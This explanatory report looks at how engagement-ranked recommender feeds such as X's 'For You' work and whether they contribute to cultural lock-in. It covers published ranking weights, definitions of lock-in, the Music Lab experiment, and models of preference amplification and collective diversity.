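# Recommender systems and lock-in risk: what platforms, regulators and researchers can change

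## How recommender systems work and what lock-in means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or news stories, for each user separately. Platforms use them because they hold far more material than anyone could look through. Early social media feeds were chronological, which means they showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Personalised ranking took over during the following two decades or so, according to an Indian Express article on Australia's plans to regulate feeds.

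Recommender systems rank content mainly by engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and viewing time. Platforms value engagement because they can count it and people who engage come back and see more advertisements. Engagement is a proxy for what people want, but not always a good one.

Lock-in is a state in which a feature of the world, such as a belief, value or institution, stays stable for a long time and is hard to reverse. Some researchers suspect that recommender systems promote lock-in because these systems learn from choices they have already influenced.

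### One feed request, from start to finish

X, formerly Twitter, is the clearest example of how a recommender system works because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, first in March 2023 and far more fully in 2026. In the accompanying documentation, X (2026) divides a request into stages.

When a user opens X, the service fetches their recent history (what they liked, answered or shared) and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, mostly from two places. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from followed accounts. Phoenix searches the rest of the platform. It turns the user's history and characteristics into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, puts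 the pool at a few thousand posts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words.

For each remaining post, a neural network then estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply, repost it, click on it or follow its author, and how likely they are to mute, block or report. JOPR counts about sixty such predictions per post. The system is designed so that a post's estimates don't depend on which other posts are in the pool. A scoring step then combines the estimates into a single number.

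X adjusts the scores before ranking the posts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Another step holds back posts that closely resemble each other, accepting slightly lower scores for more variety. The system selects 50 posts, runs a final check for spam, violence and similar content, and displays 35, with advertisements in between.

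Whatever the user does with those 35 posts enters their history, and the next request starts from that history. On a slower cycle, the system also uses recorded reactions to retrain the prediction network. This process, in which recommendations change behaviour and that behaviour trains the next recommendations, is a feedback loop. One rule in the August code shows how closed the loop can be. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account of the release, a negative reaction counts towards ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. The rule makes sense as a defence against organised mass reporting, but it also means that the only negative reactions that affect ranking are to posts the feed had already shown people.

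### The scoring rule

X's formula for the single number is short, and scores of this form are common in engagement-based ranking:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability of that action)

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the probabilities as a forecast and the weights as a judgment by the platform. The platform predicts whether a user will reply to a post and learns a moment later whether it was right. Someone at the company has to decide how much a reply should count, because that question has no right answer to observe.

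X's own figures show how much hangs on the decision. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5 and left the other two where they were. Take two invented posts, a provocative claim that draws arguments and a helpful explanation that people tend to like and pass on, with these predictions for one user:

| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score with 2023 weights | Score with 2026 weights |
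|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (provocative claim) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.235 |
| Post B (helpful explanation) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.345 | 0.260 |

For Post A, the 2023 sum is 13.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.54 + 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.575, and nearly all of it comes from replies. If the reply weight is 5 and the posts, user and predictions stay the same, the reply term falls from 0.54 to 0.20 and Post B moves ahead of Post A. The order changes once the reply weight drops below about 5.8.

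The ranking can also flip back. JOPR describes a bonus in the August code that adds 15 to the reply weight for qualifying original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. If Post A got this bonus and Post B did not, A would score 0.835 and rank well above B.

These weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will take each action, not the number of times other people have taken it. People often misread them as exchange rates between real events. After the release, some commentators divided the report weight, −234, by the like weight, 0.5, and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to correct them, Antipov reports. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

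The weights also change, so any table of them describes only one point in time. Writing about the 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, noted that platforms adjust their weights frequently and that Twitter had already changed the published file once. On 20 October 2026, two months after X published the current set, Elon Musk announced two more changes to the ranking, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

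### How the feeds of 2026 differ from older ones

In a chronological feed, following an account was almost the only way to receive its posts. Li and Gao report that X's 2023 system already drew only about half of its roughly 1,500 candidate posts from followed accounts. TikTok's main feed relies heavily on recommendations, while YouTube mixes them with subscriptions. X still favours followed accounts by reducing the scores of other accounts' posts by 25%, but its default feed is "For You", which is filled partly by a search across the whole platform. What people see therefore depends less on what they chose to follow and more on what the system infers from their behaviour.

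X's 2023 ranking network took in several thousand features describing the user, the author and the post. X says it has since removed every hand-designed feature, and that the network now infers relevance from the sequence of a user's past actions.

Some platforms also use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. X's ranking network borrows its architecture from one of them, Grok-1, but works from records of engagement rather than conversation. Other parts of X's system use language models to read posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the code X released in 2025 and found that X used Grok to moderate, label and rank posts. Staff can change how such a model labels posts by rewriting its written instructions, known as a prompt, where they once would have had to build a new classifier. Outsiders cannot easily check the prompts, which X left out of the 2025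 release. In August 2026 X again withheld the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Meta is moving in the same direction, and Bekavac and Mayer quote its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

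### Two definitions of lock-in

Formation Research, an organisation that works on lock-in, defines it very broadly. A feature of the world is locked in if it stays constant, within reasonable error bounds, between two moments that are far apart. Under this definition, lock-in can be good or bad, and the Great Wall of China counts as an example even if it loses a few bricks. Formation Research is concerned only with features of human culture, such as values, power structures and ideologies, and with cases that would be harmful, oppressive, persistent or widespread. It calls the probability of such cases "lock-in risk".

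*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "lock-in" more narrowly. It studies language models rather than recommenders, and uses the term to mean that a set of ideas, values or beliefs has become dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or die out. Its examples include geocentrism (the belief that the sun goes round the earth) and the acceptance of slavery. In the paper's mathematical model, lock-in has a stricter meaning: a belief becomes irreversibly entrenched, so that new evidence no longer corrects it.

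The definitions differ on some cases that matter for recommenders. If a country split into two political camps of equal size and stayed split along the same line for a century, Formation Research's definition would cover it because the division is a stable feature of the world, but Qiu and colleagues' would not, because neither side has become dominant. A belief that has lasted for generations only because nobody had reason to question it has been stable, but people might abandon it at the first good objection, so it would fail the test of resisting evidence.

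A recommender causes lock-in only if its effects last and are hard to reverse. Whether they last is hard to test because personalised feeds are at most a couple of decades old, so nobody has observed one holding a belief in place for a century. Researchers have to rely on shorter-term signs, such as shrinking variety or opinions that don't move back after a feed changes.

### What lock-in is not

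Three other complaints about feeds are often confused with lock-in. The best known is the filter bubble, a feed made up almost entirely of content that fits one belief or taste. A person can spend a month in a bubble and then leave it by following new accounts or losing interest, in which case nothing has locked in. It is also unclear how common bubbles are. Qiu and colleagues note experiments and observational studies on both sides, and systematic reviews that reach no firm conclusion. Some feeds instead promote content that users disagree with. Researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the posts in their "Following" and "For You" feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to gain prominence in "For You", according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

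Polarisation concerns the distance between groups. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and how warmly they feel towards the other. That gap can widen before an election and narrow after it, which is polarisation without lock-in. Lock-in without polarisation is just as possible. Qiu and colleagues worry about a scenario close to this, in which a whole population converges on one false belief and hardly any polarisation remains.

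Compulsive use is a problem of time and self-control. Emilia Bellucci, an information systems lecturer at Deakin University, told The Indian Express that more data lets platforms better predict what will keep people engaged and "ultimately addicted". But someone who cannot stop scrolling may watch dance videos one month and woodworking the next without the feed affecting their convictions, while ten minutes a day could in principle be enough to keep a belief in place. A measure that cuts screen time may therefore do nothing about lock-in.

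### Who can change what

Platforms directly control the weights, the re-ranking rules, the prompts and the default feed, and they can change any of these without asking anyone. X did so when it cut its reply weight.

Regulators impose duties on platforms rather than setting ranking weights themselves. The main example is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including those arising from recommender design. These platforms must also explain their main ranking parameters, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and give approved researchers access to data. Australia has proposed going further on defaults by requiring platforms to ask every user whether a personalised feed or a feed of followed accounts should come first.

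Researchers can measure what feeds do and test alternatives, though they can't order a platform to change or change it from the inside. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation to see how other scoring rules would affect the spread of low-credibility posts. The Stanford-led team wrote a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed by the person's stated values. Much of this work depends on what platforms choose, or are legally required, to reveal. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and had to stop at 13 points where the running system relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released.

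## Why recommenders are a place to act on lock-in

Alfie Lamerton, the founder of Formation Research, sets out the case for changing recommenders in *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*. He is worried about what he calls anti-rational ideologies, meaning belief systems that survive by disabling criticism instead of answering it. His argument has four steps:

1. Engagement is only a proxy for what people want, so a recommender that maximises engagement is not aligned with its users' preferences.
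2. Ranking by engagement narrows what each person sees, because the system responds to interest in one kind of content by showing more of it.
3. A narrow feed shields ideas from criticism, because objections and counterexamples stop appearing in it.
4. An ideology that disables criticism can then last for a very long time.

Lamerton illustrates this with Alice, who joins an imaginary platform with a mild preference for blue over green. At first she looks at posts about both, but she engages more with the blue ones, so the recommender shows her more of them. Some of those posts are persuasive or extreme, and her preference hardens. Eventually she sees so few posts about green that she forgets the arguments for it.

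### How well the four steps hold up

The first step is hard to dispute, since none of the actions in X's formula measures what a user would want on reflection. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) goes further and challenges the common defence that recommenders estimate people's preferences and so find items that are good for them. But Lamerton's argument depends on this step less than it seems to. Alice did prefer blue, so a recommender that measured her preferences perfectly would still have given her mostly blue posts, though perhaps fewer extreme ones. A better measure of preference could therefore correct the misalignment without stopping the narrowing.

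The evidence that ranking narrows what people see is mixed. In theory, ranking by relevance leads to polarisation if people's opinions follow the content they consume, according to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026). Lamerton cites two research reviews that report filter bubbles on real platforms. In Hendrix's interview *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (2021), Jonathan Stray, who studies recommenders at the University of California, Berkeley, called the filter bubble idea plausible but apparently false. He cited studies finding that news chosen by algorithms is about as ideologically varied as news chosen by people. An essay he co-wrote, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, concludes that social media broadens the range of information most users get.

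Whether a feed narrows what people see depends on what it is compared with. A feed can offer less variety than the platform as a whole but more than a person's home town. Stray told Hendrix about a study in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which people who stayed off Facebook for a week became more polarised, because the people they knew offline were so alike.

Whether a narrow feed protects ideas from criticism depends on how people respond to the criticism they see. Stray (2021), in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, warns that showing people more opposing views can worsen polarisation under some conditions. He told Hendrix that tone matters, since it is hard to listen to someone hostile. An ideology could therefore be quite safe in a feed full of insulting critics. And someone with a narrow feed may still hear good objections at work or at home.

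Lamerton gives the least support for the last step, that such an ideology could endure. He says that anti-rational ideologies may be able to last, but gives no example of a feed keeping one alive. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a partial parallel from research on conflict. Conflicts escalate in a cycle in which each side distrusts the other more, positions harden, and pressure for uniform opinion grows within each camp. Some end in "intractable conflict", where the structures have become rigid and de-escalation is very difficult. That would be a lasting division between two camps, though, not the dominance of one ideology. Even an ideology that dominated people's feeds would also have to overcome the ways societies correct themselves. One contributor to the discussion under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points to the free press, independent courts and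 elections.

Lamerton concedes that the evidence linking recommenders to polarisation is inconclusive. One study he cites found that YouTube amplified extreme content but Reddit and Gab did not. Another found that YouTube was not perpetuating extreme ideas, possibly because the company had changed its recommender in 2019, before the study. Lamerton leaves open whether recommenders add to polarisation or only make it visible. The philosopher Dan Williams leans towards the second view. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), he argues that social media removed the gatekeepers of older media and revealed views that many people already held.

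### Causing a problem and being a good place to fix it

After these concessions, Lamerton argues that recommenders look like a strong place to intervene whether or not they cause filter bubbles or polarisation. Similarly, some water companies add fluoride to tap water to reduce tooth decay because nearly everyone drinks it, even though tap water doesn't cause the decay. Stray takes the same position on polarisation, saying that social media does not seem to be a primary driver of it at the country level but could be a useful place to act in divided societies.

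"Regardless" is a little too strong, however. Fluoride helps because it affects teeth. Similarly, changing a feed can help even if today's feeds aren't the cause of the problem, but only if feeds have some effect on what people believe or choose.

Stray's aim also differs from Lamerton's, which is to prevent lock-in. Stray wants to reduce hostility between groups by making conflict more constructive, not by eliminating it. A ranking change could also reduce hostility by producing a false consensus, but that would make lock-in worse. Constructive conflict suits Lamerton's aim much better, since people who still disagree can correct one another.

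### The Music Lab experiment

Some of the best evidence that a display can influence a culture comes from an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website called Music Lab where 14,341 people could listen to 48 pop songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most participants came from a website popular with American teenagers and young adults.

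A fifth of the participants, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. The researchers could therefore compare several histories, which is never possible in real culture.

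The experiment ran twice, both times with about 700 people in each of the eight worlds and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first run, which had 7,149 participants, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, which had 7,192, the eight worlds showed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. In both runs, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds. If a song had 6% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, that pair would contribute four percentage points. The differences were larger between worlds than between random halves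 of the independent group. Inequality and unpredictability were both higher in the second run.

Quality still had some effect on a song's success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity in the independent group, where nobody could see what others had chosen. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The sorted list in the second run was a very simple recommender. It ordered songs by what earlier users had done, and that order influenced later users, though everyone in a world saw the same list. Sorting may not explain the whole increase between the runs, because the layout also changed, as did the participants, 36% of whom were female in the first run and 74% in the second. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which also have marketing and critics.

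The experiment's main limitation as evidence about lock-in is its short time span. The runs lasted 69 and 83 days, and each person could take part only once. The experiment shows that visible popularity can change which songs succeed, but it did not test whether anyone's taste changed or how hard it would have been to displace a successful song.

### Algorithms as selectors

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to culture in general. It describes culture as evolving through variation (new ideas and practices appear), transmission (people learn them from one another) and selection (some become more common than others). Recommenders influence which songs and beliefs people pass on and keep, though they don't create new ones.

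People have long used rules of thumb to decide whom and what to copy, such as following the majority, the successful or people like themselves. Many recommenders automate these rules. A popularity ranking favours what most people already choose, while collaborative filtering recommends what people with similar histories liked. Twitter's "Who to follow" feature disproportionately benefited users who were already the most popular. Creators also adapt by making what they expect the system to distribute widely, so recommenders influence what content is available to recommend.

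Brinkmann and colleagues call these feedback loops "potent leverage points" for aligning recommenders with human values, but their paper offers a framework and conjectures and doesn't measure how much culture has narrowed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise says only that the loops may make culture more uniform or entrench particular norms. Selection by algorithm need not lead to stagnation. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2024) found in a simulation that culture accumulated best when people learned both from their social networks and through a simple algorithm. The algorithm mattered more when the networks were sparse.

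### Why start with recommenders

Television, advertising and schools influence people too. Four practical advantages make recommenders attractive to anyone looking for somewhere to start.

One reason to act on recommenders is their reach. In an earlier essay, Vendrov and Nixon collected figures for daily use: about 1 billion hours on Facebook in 2017, more than 1 billion on YouTube in 2019 and 140 million on Netflix in 2017. Together that is about 90 million people using these services at any given moment, although recommendations did not drive all of that use. However, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe. If these people, who are most at risk, go looking for such content, a default feed that shows less of it may do little for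 them.

Another advantage is that few people have to agree to a change. Changing what a country's children learn can involve ministries, exam boards, publishers and thousands of teachers, whereas a few people at X can change a ranking weight. But they may not want to. Vendrov and Nixon suggest that companies underinvest in better recommenders because the research is difficult and much of the benefit would go to others.

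Platforms can also change their settings quickly, as X did with its reply weight, and small changes might be enough. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (2021) simulated a network in which a recommender suggested new connections between people. Replacing a small share of those suggestions, for example with links between people who disagreed, was enough to reverse the recommender's effect on two measures of division. Real users may respond less readily than simulated ones, and a company can undo a good change as quickly as it made it.

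Finally, platforms can measure the effect of a ranking change by showing different rankings to randomly chosen groups of users. Stray recommends monitoring polarisation continuously with tools such as the "feeling thermometer", a survey question about how warmly people feel towards a group. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports that alternative rankings reduced polarisation without losing engagement. However, nobody has a comparable measure for lock-in, and such experiments are far too short to observe it.

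### Three points of intervention

Lamerton adapts a list that Stray wrote to address polarisation, which names moderation, ranking and the interface as places to intervene. Moderation determines what content is available on the platform, and on X it includes removing posts that break the rules. Ranking determines who sees which content, and in X's pipeline it includes the weights. The interface covers how content looks and what controls people have, such as X's buttons and the choice between "Following" and "For You".

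Ranking matters even when moderation removes nothing. Sergas, Tkalcic and Ferwerda (2026) point out that the order of a fixed set of articles can determine whether a reader first meets views they share or views they reject. Small interface changes can also affect how people behave. Stray told Hendrix that on a Reddit science forum, a three-line notice about appropriate comments nearly halved the number that moderators had to delete. In another study, people given a "respect" button instead of a "like" button were more willing to click it on arguments they disagreed with but thought were sound.

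The main proposals for reducing lock-in risk fit Stray's scheme as follows:

| Lever | Where it acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| New optimisation target | Ranking | What the score rewards |
| Diversity and bridging objectives | Ranking | How much variety, or approval across groups, counts |
| User-controlled feeds | Interface and ranking | Who chooses the ranking rule |
| Exposure audits | None directly | What people know about the effects of all three |
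| Legal duties | Any of the three | What the company must do or offer |

This report does not treat moderation as a separate intervention. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that moderation will only affect a small amount of content, because most divisive posts break no rule. Moderation could also worsen lock-in, since a platform that removes posts may remove criticism that would have corrected a bad idea. Lamerton warns against interventions that suppress disagreement or give one central authority control over content.

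### Objections

Schools, states and families also pass on values, and did so long before recommenders existed. Totalitarian regimes, one of Lamerton's examples of lock-in, did not need recommenders to keep whole societies from changing. Williams argues in *Scapegoating the Algorithm* that America's problems with truth and trust have deeper causes than social media, and Stray notes that polarisation in the United States has risen fastest among older people, who use the internet less. Changing feeds can still be worthwhile without addressing the largest cause, but these other influences limit how much to expect from it. For example, a government that controlled the schools, the press and the courts could keep a doctrine in place even if X ranked its posts well.

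A different objection is that culture has kept changing under recommenders. On Williams's account, social media helped to make populist and culturally conservative views normal after older media had kept them at the margins. Lamerton could reply that rapid superficial change can hide deeper stability. For example, a platform's hit songs might change every week while its users stay divided along the same political line. That is possible, but anyone who believes it is happening should be able to name a belief or division that has stopped changing because of recommenders, and Lamerton names none. The objection therefore weakens the claim that recommenders are already locking culture in, but it does less to weaken a warning about what they might do later.

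The objection most relevant to future work is that AI assistants may take over the recommender's role. People who ask a chatbot what happened today have less need of a feed. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses the view that large AI models are cultural technologies, closer to markets or the printing press than to minds, because they summarise and reorganise what people have produced. Brinkmann and colleagues also expect the kind of influence to change, since recommenders shape preferences indirectly, by how they position items, whereas language models can influence them through argument. Qiu and colleagues found sudden and lasting drops in diversity in data on real use of ChatGPT-type chatbots after new GPT versions were released, which fits their hypothesis that chatbots and users reinforce one another's beliefs.

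AI can also prompt change in a culture that has stopped developing. One study used an algorithm to rate the decisions of professional Go players. The ratings barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the AI program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players also began to invent moves that neither earlier humans nor AlphaGo had used. A later experiment by some of the same researchers, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025), found that people can preserve strategies discovered by machines if they can learn them and recognise that they work better. This encouraging result may not carry over to political and moral ideas, which rarely get as clear a test as winning or losing a game.

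Some of the work on recommenders would still be useful if assistants replaced them. An assistant also selects what people see, and someone has to decide what it should optimise for and how much control users get. Vendrov and Nixon's main reason for working on recommenders was that the work could carry over to other AI systems. They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the problem of aligning far more capable AI, though Vendrov had very low confidence in the essay's numbers. Methods that reorder a list or rely on outside audits would need rethinking, because an assistant often gives a single answer in a private conversation that outside auditors cannot see.

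## How feedback loops narrow tastes and beliefs

In Alice's story, a mild preference for blue hardens as her feed fills with blue posts. The story is plausible, but it doesn't show how strong the loop has to be or where it stops. Researchers have built mathematical models to find out. The three that cover most of the subject deal with one person's tastes, a population's shopping and listening, and beliefs that people share with an AI system.

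A model shows only what would happen if its assumptions were true. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and noted that simulations let researchers repeat a run and change one setting at a time, which they can rarely do on a real platform. But simulations also rely on strong assumptions that may not match how people behave. The results of all three models depend heavily on such assumptions.

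### One user: preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) modelled a single user and a single recommender in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. They use "preference amplification" to mean that a person's interests narrow towards whatever the recommender shows.

In the model, a list of numbers x describes each item and another list u describes the user's estimated tastes. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's score, s. A positive score means that the user will probably like the item. Each round then has four steps:

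1. The recommender picks an item at random, favouring high scores. An item's chance is e^(βs) divided by the sum of e^(βs) over all items. A larger β gives the top-scoring items more of the feed.
2. The recommender predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).
3. The user reacts. The real probability of liking the item is σ(s) + γ × α × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²).
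4. The recommender adjusts u to fit the reaction better.

The important assumption, which Kalimeris and colleagues call drift, is in the third step. The user likes the item a little more than predicted if the score is positive, and a little less if it is negative. Drift is strongest at scores of about 0.7 and −0.7 and weakens at more extreme scores, because people with firm opinions change less. The user's sensitivity is γ, a number between 0 and 1. The factor α, which equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, keeps the probability between 0 and 1.

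On average, the fourth step changes the user's list as follows, where η is the learning rate:

new u = u + η × sum over items of (chance of showing x × γ × α × r(s) × x)

The recommender's estimate of the user is always slightly too mild, because the user drifts further while the recommender corrects it.

Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the items vary along every dimension of the model, this process has only one fixed point, meaning a state that further recommendations leave unchanged. That point is u = 0, where the user is indifferent to everything. It is unstable, so a user who starts near it moves away. From any start other than u = 0, u gets longer in every round, however small γ is, because the update amounts to multiplying u by a matrix that stretches it in every direction.

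Preferences can lock in even without a stable fixed point, because their direction can be very stable while their strength never settles. If the items' features are uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero in each round and never changes sign, so a user who starts out slightly disliking a topic will never come to like it.

### Alice's feed, round by round

Suppose Alice's platform has only two topics, blue and green, and her scores for them start at 0.2 and −0.1. The recommender therefore predicts that she will like 55% of blue posts and 48% of green ones. Let β = 2, γ = 0.5 and η = 1, values that Kalimeris and colleagues used in simulations.

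In the first round, blue gets e^0.4/(e^0.4 + e^−0.2) = 65% of the feed. Drift adds 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.448 = 0.10 to Alice's chance of liking a blue post, which makes it 65% instead of the predicted 55%. The recommender therefore raises the blue score by 0.65 × 0.10, to about 0.27. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Rounds completed | Blue score | Green score | Blue's share of the feed | Alice's chance of liking a blue post | Alice's chance of liking a green post |
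|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 65% | 65% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 68% | 69% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.14 | 73% | 74% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.46 | −0.16 | 78% | 78% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.73 | −0.20 | 86% | 84% | 35% |
| 10 | 1.27 | −0.24 | 95% | 85% | 32% |

Alice's feed changes more than her preferences do. After ten rounds it shows almost no green posts, though she would still like about a third of them if she saw them. Her liking for blue has hardly changed since the sixth round, because preferences drift less as they get stronger.

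The outcome also depends on Alice's starting scores. If she had begun at 0.2 for blue and 0.1 for green, both scores would have risen. Blue would have risen faster at first, but green would have caught up as blue's drift faded, and the two topics would eventually have shared the feed about equally. In this model, a topic disappears permanently only if the user starts out disliking it.

### How much the amplification result proves

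Kalimeris and colleagues also ran simulations with 100,000 invented items and with real ratings of films and songs. Scores moved towards the extremes, and the feed concentrated on items similar to those the user had seemed to like at the start. Higher values of β sped up this concentration. Even when one type of content made up only 0.1% of the items, its share of the feed kept growing for users inclined towards it. In a three-week test on Facebook, showing fewer borderline-nudity videos to people who had been seeing many of them raised their overall activity by up to 2%, but the test did not measure whether anyone's tastes had shifted.

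The theorem is less surprising than it looks, because Kalimeris and colleagues assume that people always react a little more extremely than the recommender predicts. A recommender that learns from those reactions can only become more extreme in its predictions. The proof doesn't establish whether real people react this way. It also doesn't show how fast preferences grow, which the paper lists as an open question. The model leaves out the effects of friends, boredom and new topics on Alice's preferences.

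Dean and Morgenstern's *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) reaches a similar result with a slightly different model, in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. In this model, if a person's affinity for an item is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and each viewing has a strength of 0.1, then 20 viewings in a row raise the affinity to 0.81. A person who starts at −0.2 ends at −0.81, so repeatedly showing people what they dislike makes them dislike it more.

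But Dean and Morgenstern also found that a recommender can avoid amplifying a person's preferences. If it knows their initial preferences and the available items are varied enough, it can choose a mix whose effects nearly cancel out, leaving those preferences almost unchanged. Amplification is therefore partly a design choice, which is the idea behind proposals to penalise preference shift.

### A population: the diversity paradox

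Individual diversity is the variety of items one person sees or consumes, and collective diversity is the variety of consumption across the population. The two can move in opposite directions, so we can infer little about a whole culture from one person's narrowing.

A recommender can increase the variety each person hears while reducing the variety across the group. For example, if four listeners each play a different band ten times, each person hears one band and the group hears four. If a recommender then leads everyone to play bands A and B five times each, each person hears two bands instead of one, but the group hears two instead of four. Some studies have reported this pattern on real platforms, and researchers call it the diversity paradox.

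Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of shopping and music listening to see how the pattern develops. The model starts from real records of what people bought or played. This is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour instead of ratings. Each time a simulated user chooses an item, one of two things happens:

- With probability η, called the adoption rate, the user picks from the recommender's top 20 items, favouring those with higher scores. (This η has nothing to do with the learning rate above.)
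- Otherwise, the user chooses independently from a set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% items from the user's own history and 20% unfamiliar ones.

In an independent choice, the chance of picking an item is proportional to e^(V/τ), where τ reflects how much the user explores and V is the item's appeal:

V = c + G × log(1 + n) + λ/(1 + n) + random noise

Here n is the item's popularity, G measures how unevenly the user has spread past choices, and λ boosts rare items. The term c, the user's average activity, is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the choice. At the end of each simulated month, the recommender retrains on everything users have just chosen, including the choices it influenced.

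The Amazon data covered 1,021 users and 1,448 items after filtering, and the data from Last.fm, a music service, covered 366 users and 9,254 artists. Barlacchi and colleagues tested eight recommendation algorithms at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each combination five times. They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, the inequality measure used in the Music Lab experiment, so a higher Gini means less diversity.

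| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity at higher adoption rates | Small changes that differ by algorithm | Clearly higher |
| Individual diversity over the 24 months | Falls steadily | Falls quickly, then more slowly |
| Collective diversity at higher adoption rates | Generally lower | Small, irregular changes |
| Collective diversity over the 24 months | Falls, then slows | Falls, then slows |
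| Overlap between users' choices over the 24 months | Rises sharply | Falls very slightly |

The largest collective effect came from SpectralCF, an algorithm that uses patterns in the whole network of users and items. On Amazon, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. In one example, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user already has, sent more buyers to niche products, so the effect can depend heavily on the choice of algorithm.

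A few months earlier, the same team had concluded from Amazon data that the feedback loop makes individual purchases more diverse (*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, 2025). In their 2026 paper, they call that gain illusory. People who rely more on recommendations may end up with more varied consumption than people who rely on them less, but everyone's consumption becomes less varied over time.

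That conclusion needs caution because individual diversity fell at every adoption rate, including zero, where simulated users ignored the recommender. This was presumably because their independent choices also drew on popular items and their own past. On Last.fm, the users who relied most on recommendations were still the most diverse at the end. The simulation shows that people who repeat their past choices become less varied, but it doesn't show that recommendations cause the narrowing.

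The individual measure also has weaknesses. It covers only items a person has already consumed, and records how evenly they spread their attention, not how many items they try. Each of the four listeners above would score 0 both before and after the recommender doubled the number of bands they heard. The measure can also rise without any change in habits. Someone who has bought five products once each has a Gini of 0, but after two years of buying coffee weekly and light bulbs yearly, their accumulated purchases will look very uneven.

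The evidence for a loss of collective diversity is stronger, at least for Amazon, because concentration there generally increased with the adoption rate. This loss is also more worrying for lock-in, because a person with narrow tastes can discover something new through other people only if those people like different things.

### Beliefs: the lock-in hypothesis

Beliefs, unlike tastes, can be false, and Qiu and colleagues modelled how a group could become certain of a false one. Under their lock-in hypothesis, which is about chatbots rather than recommenders, people become more confident when a chatbot repeats their beliefs back to them, and the next version of the chatbot learns from those more confident people.

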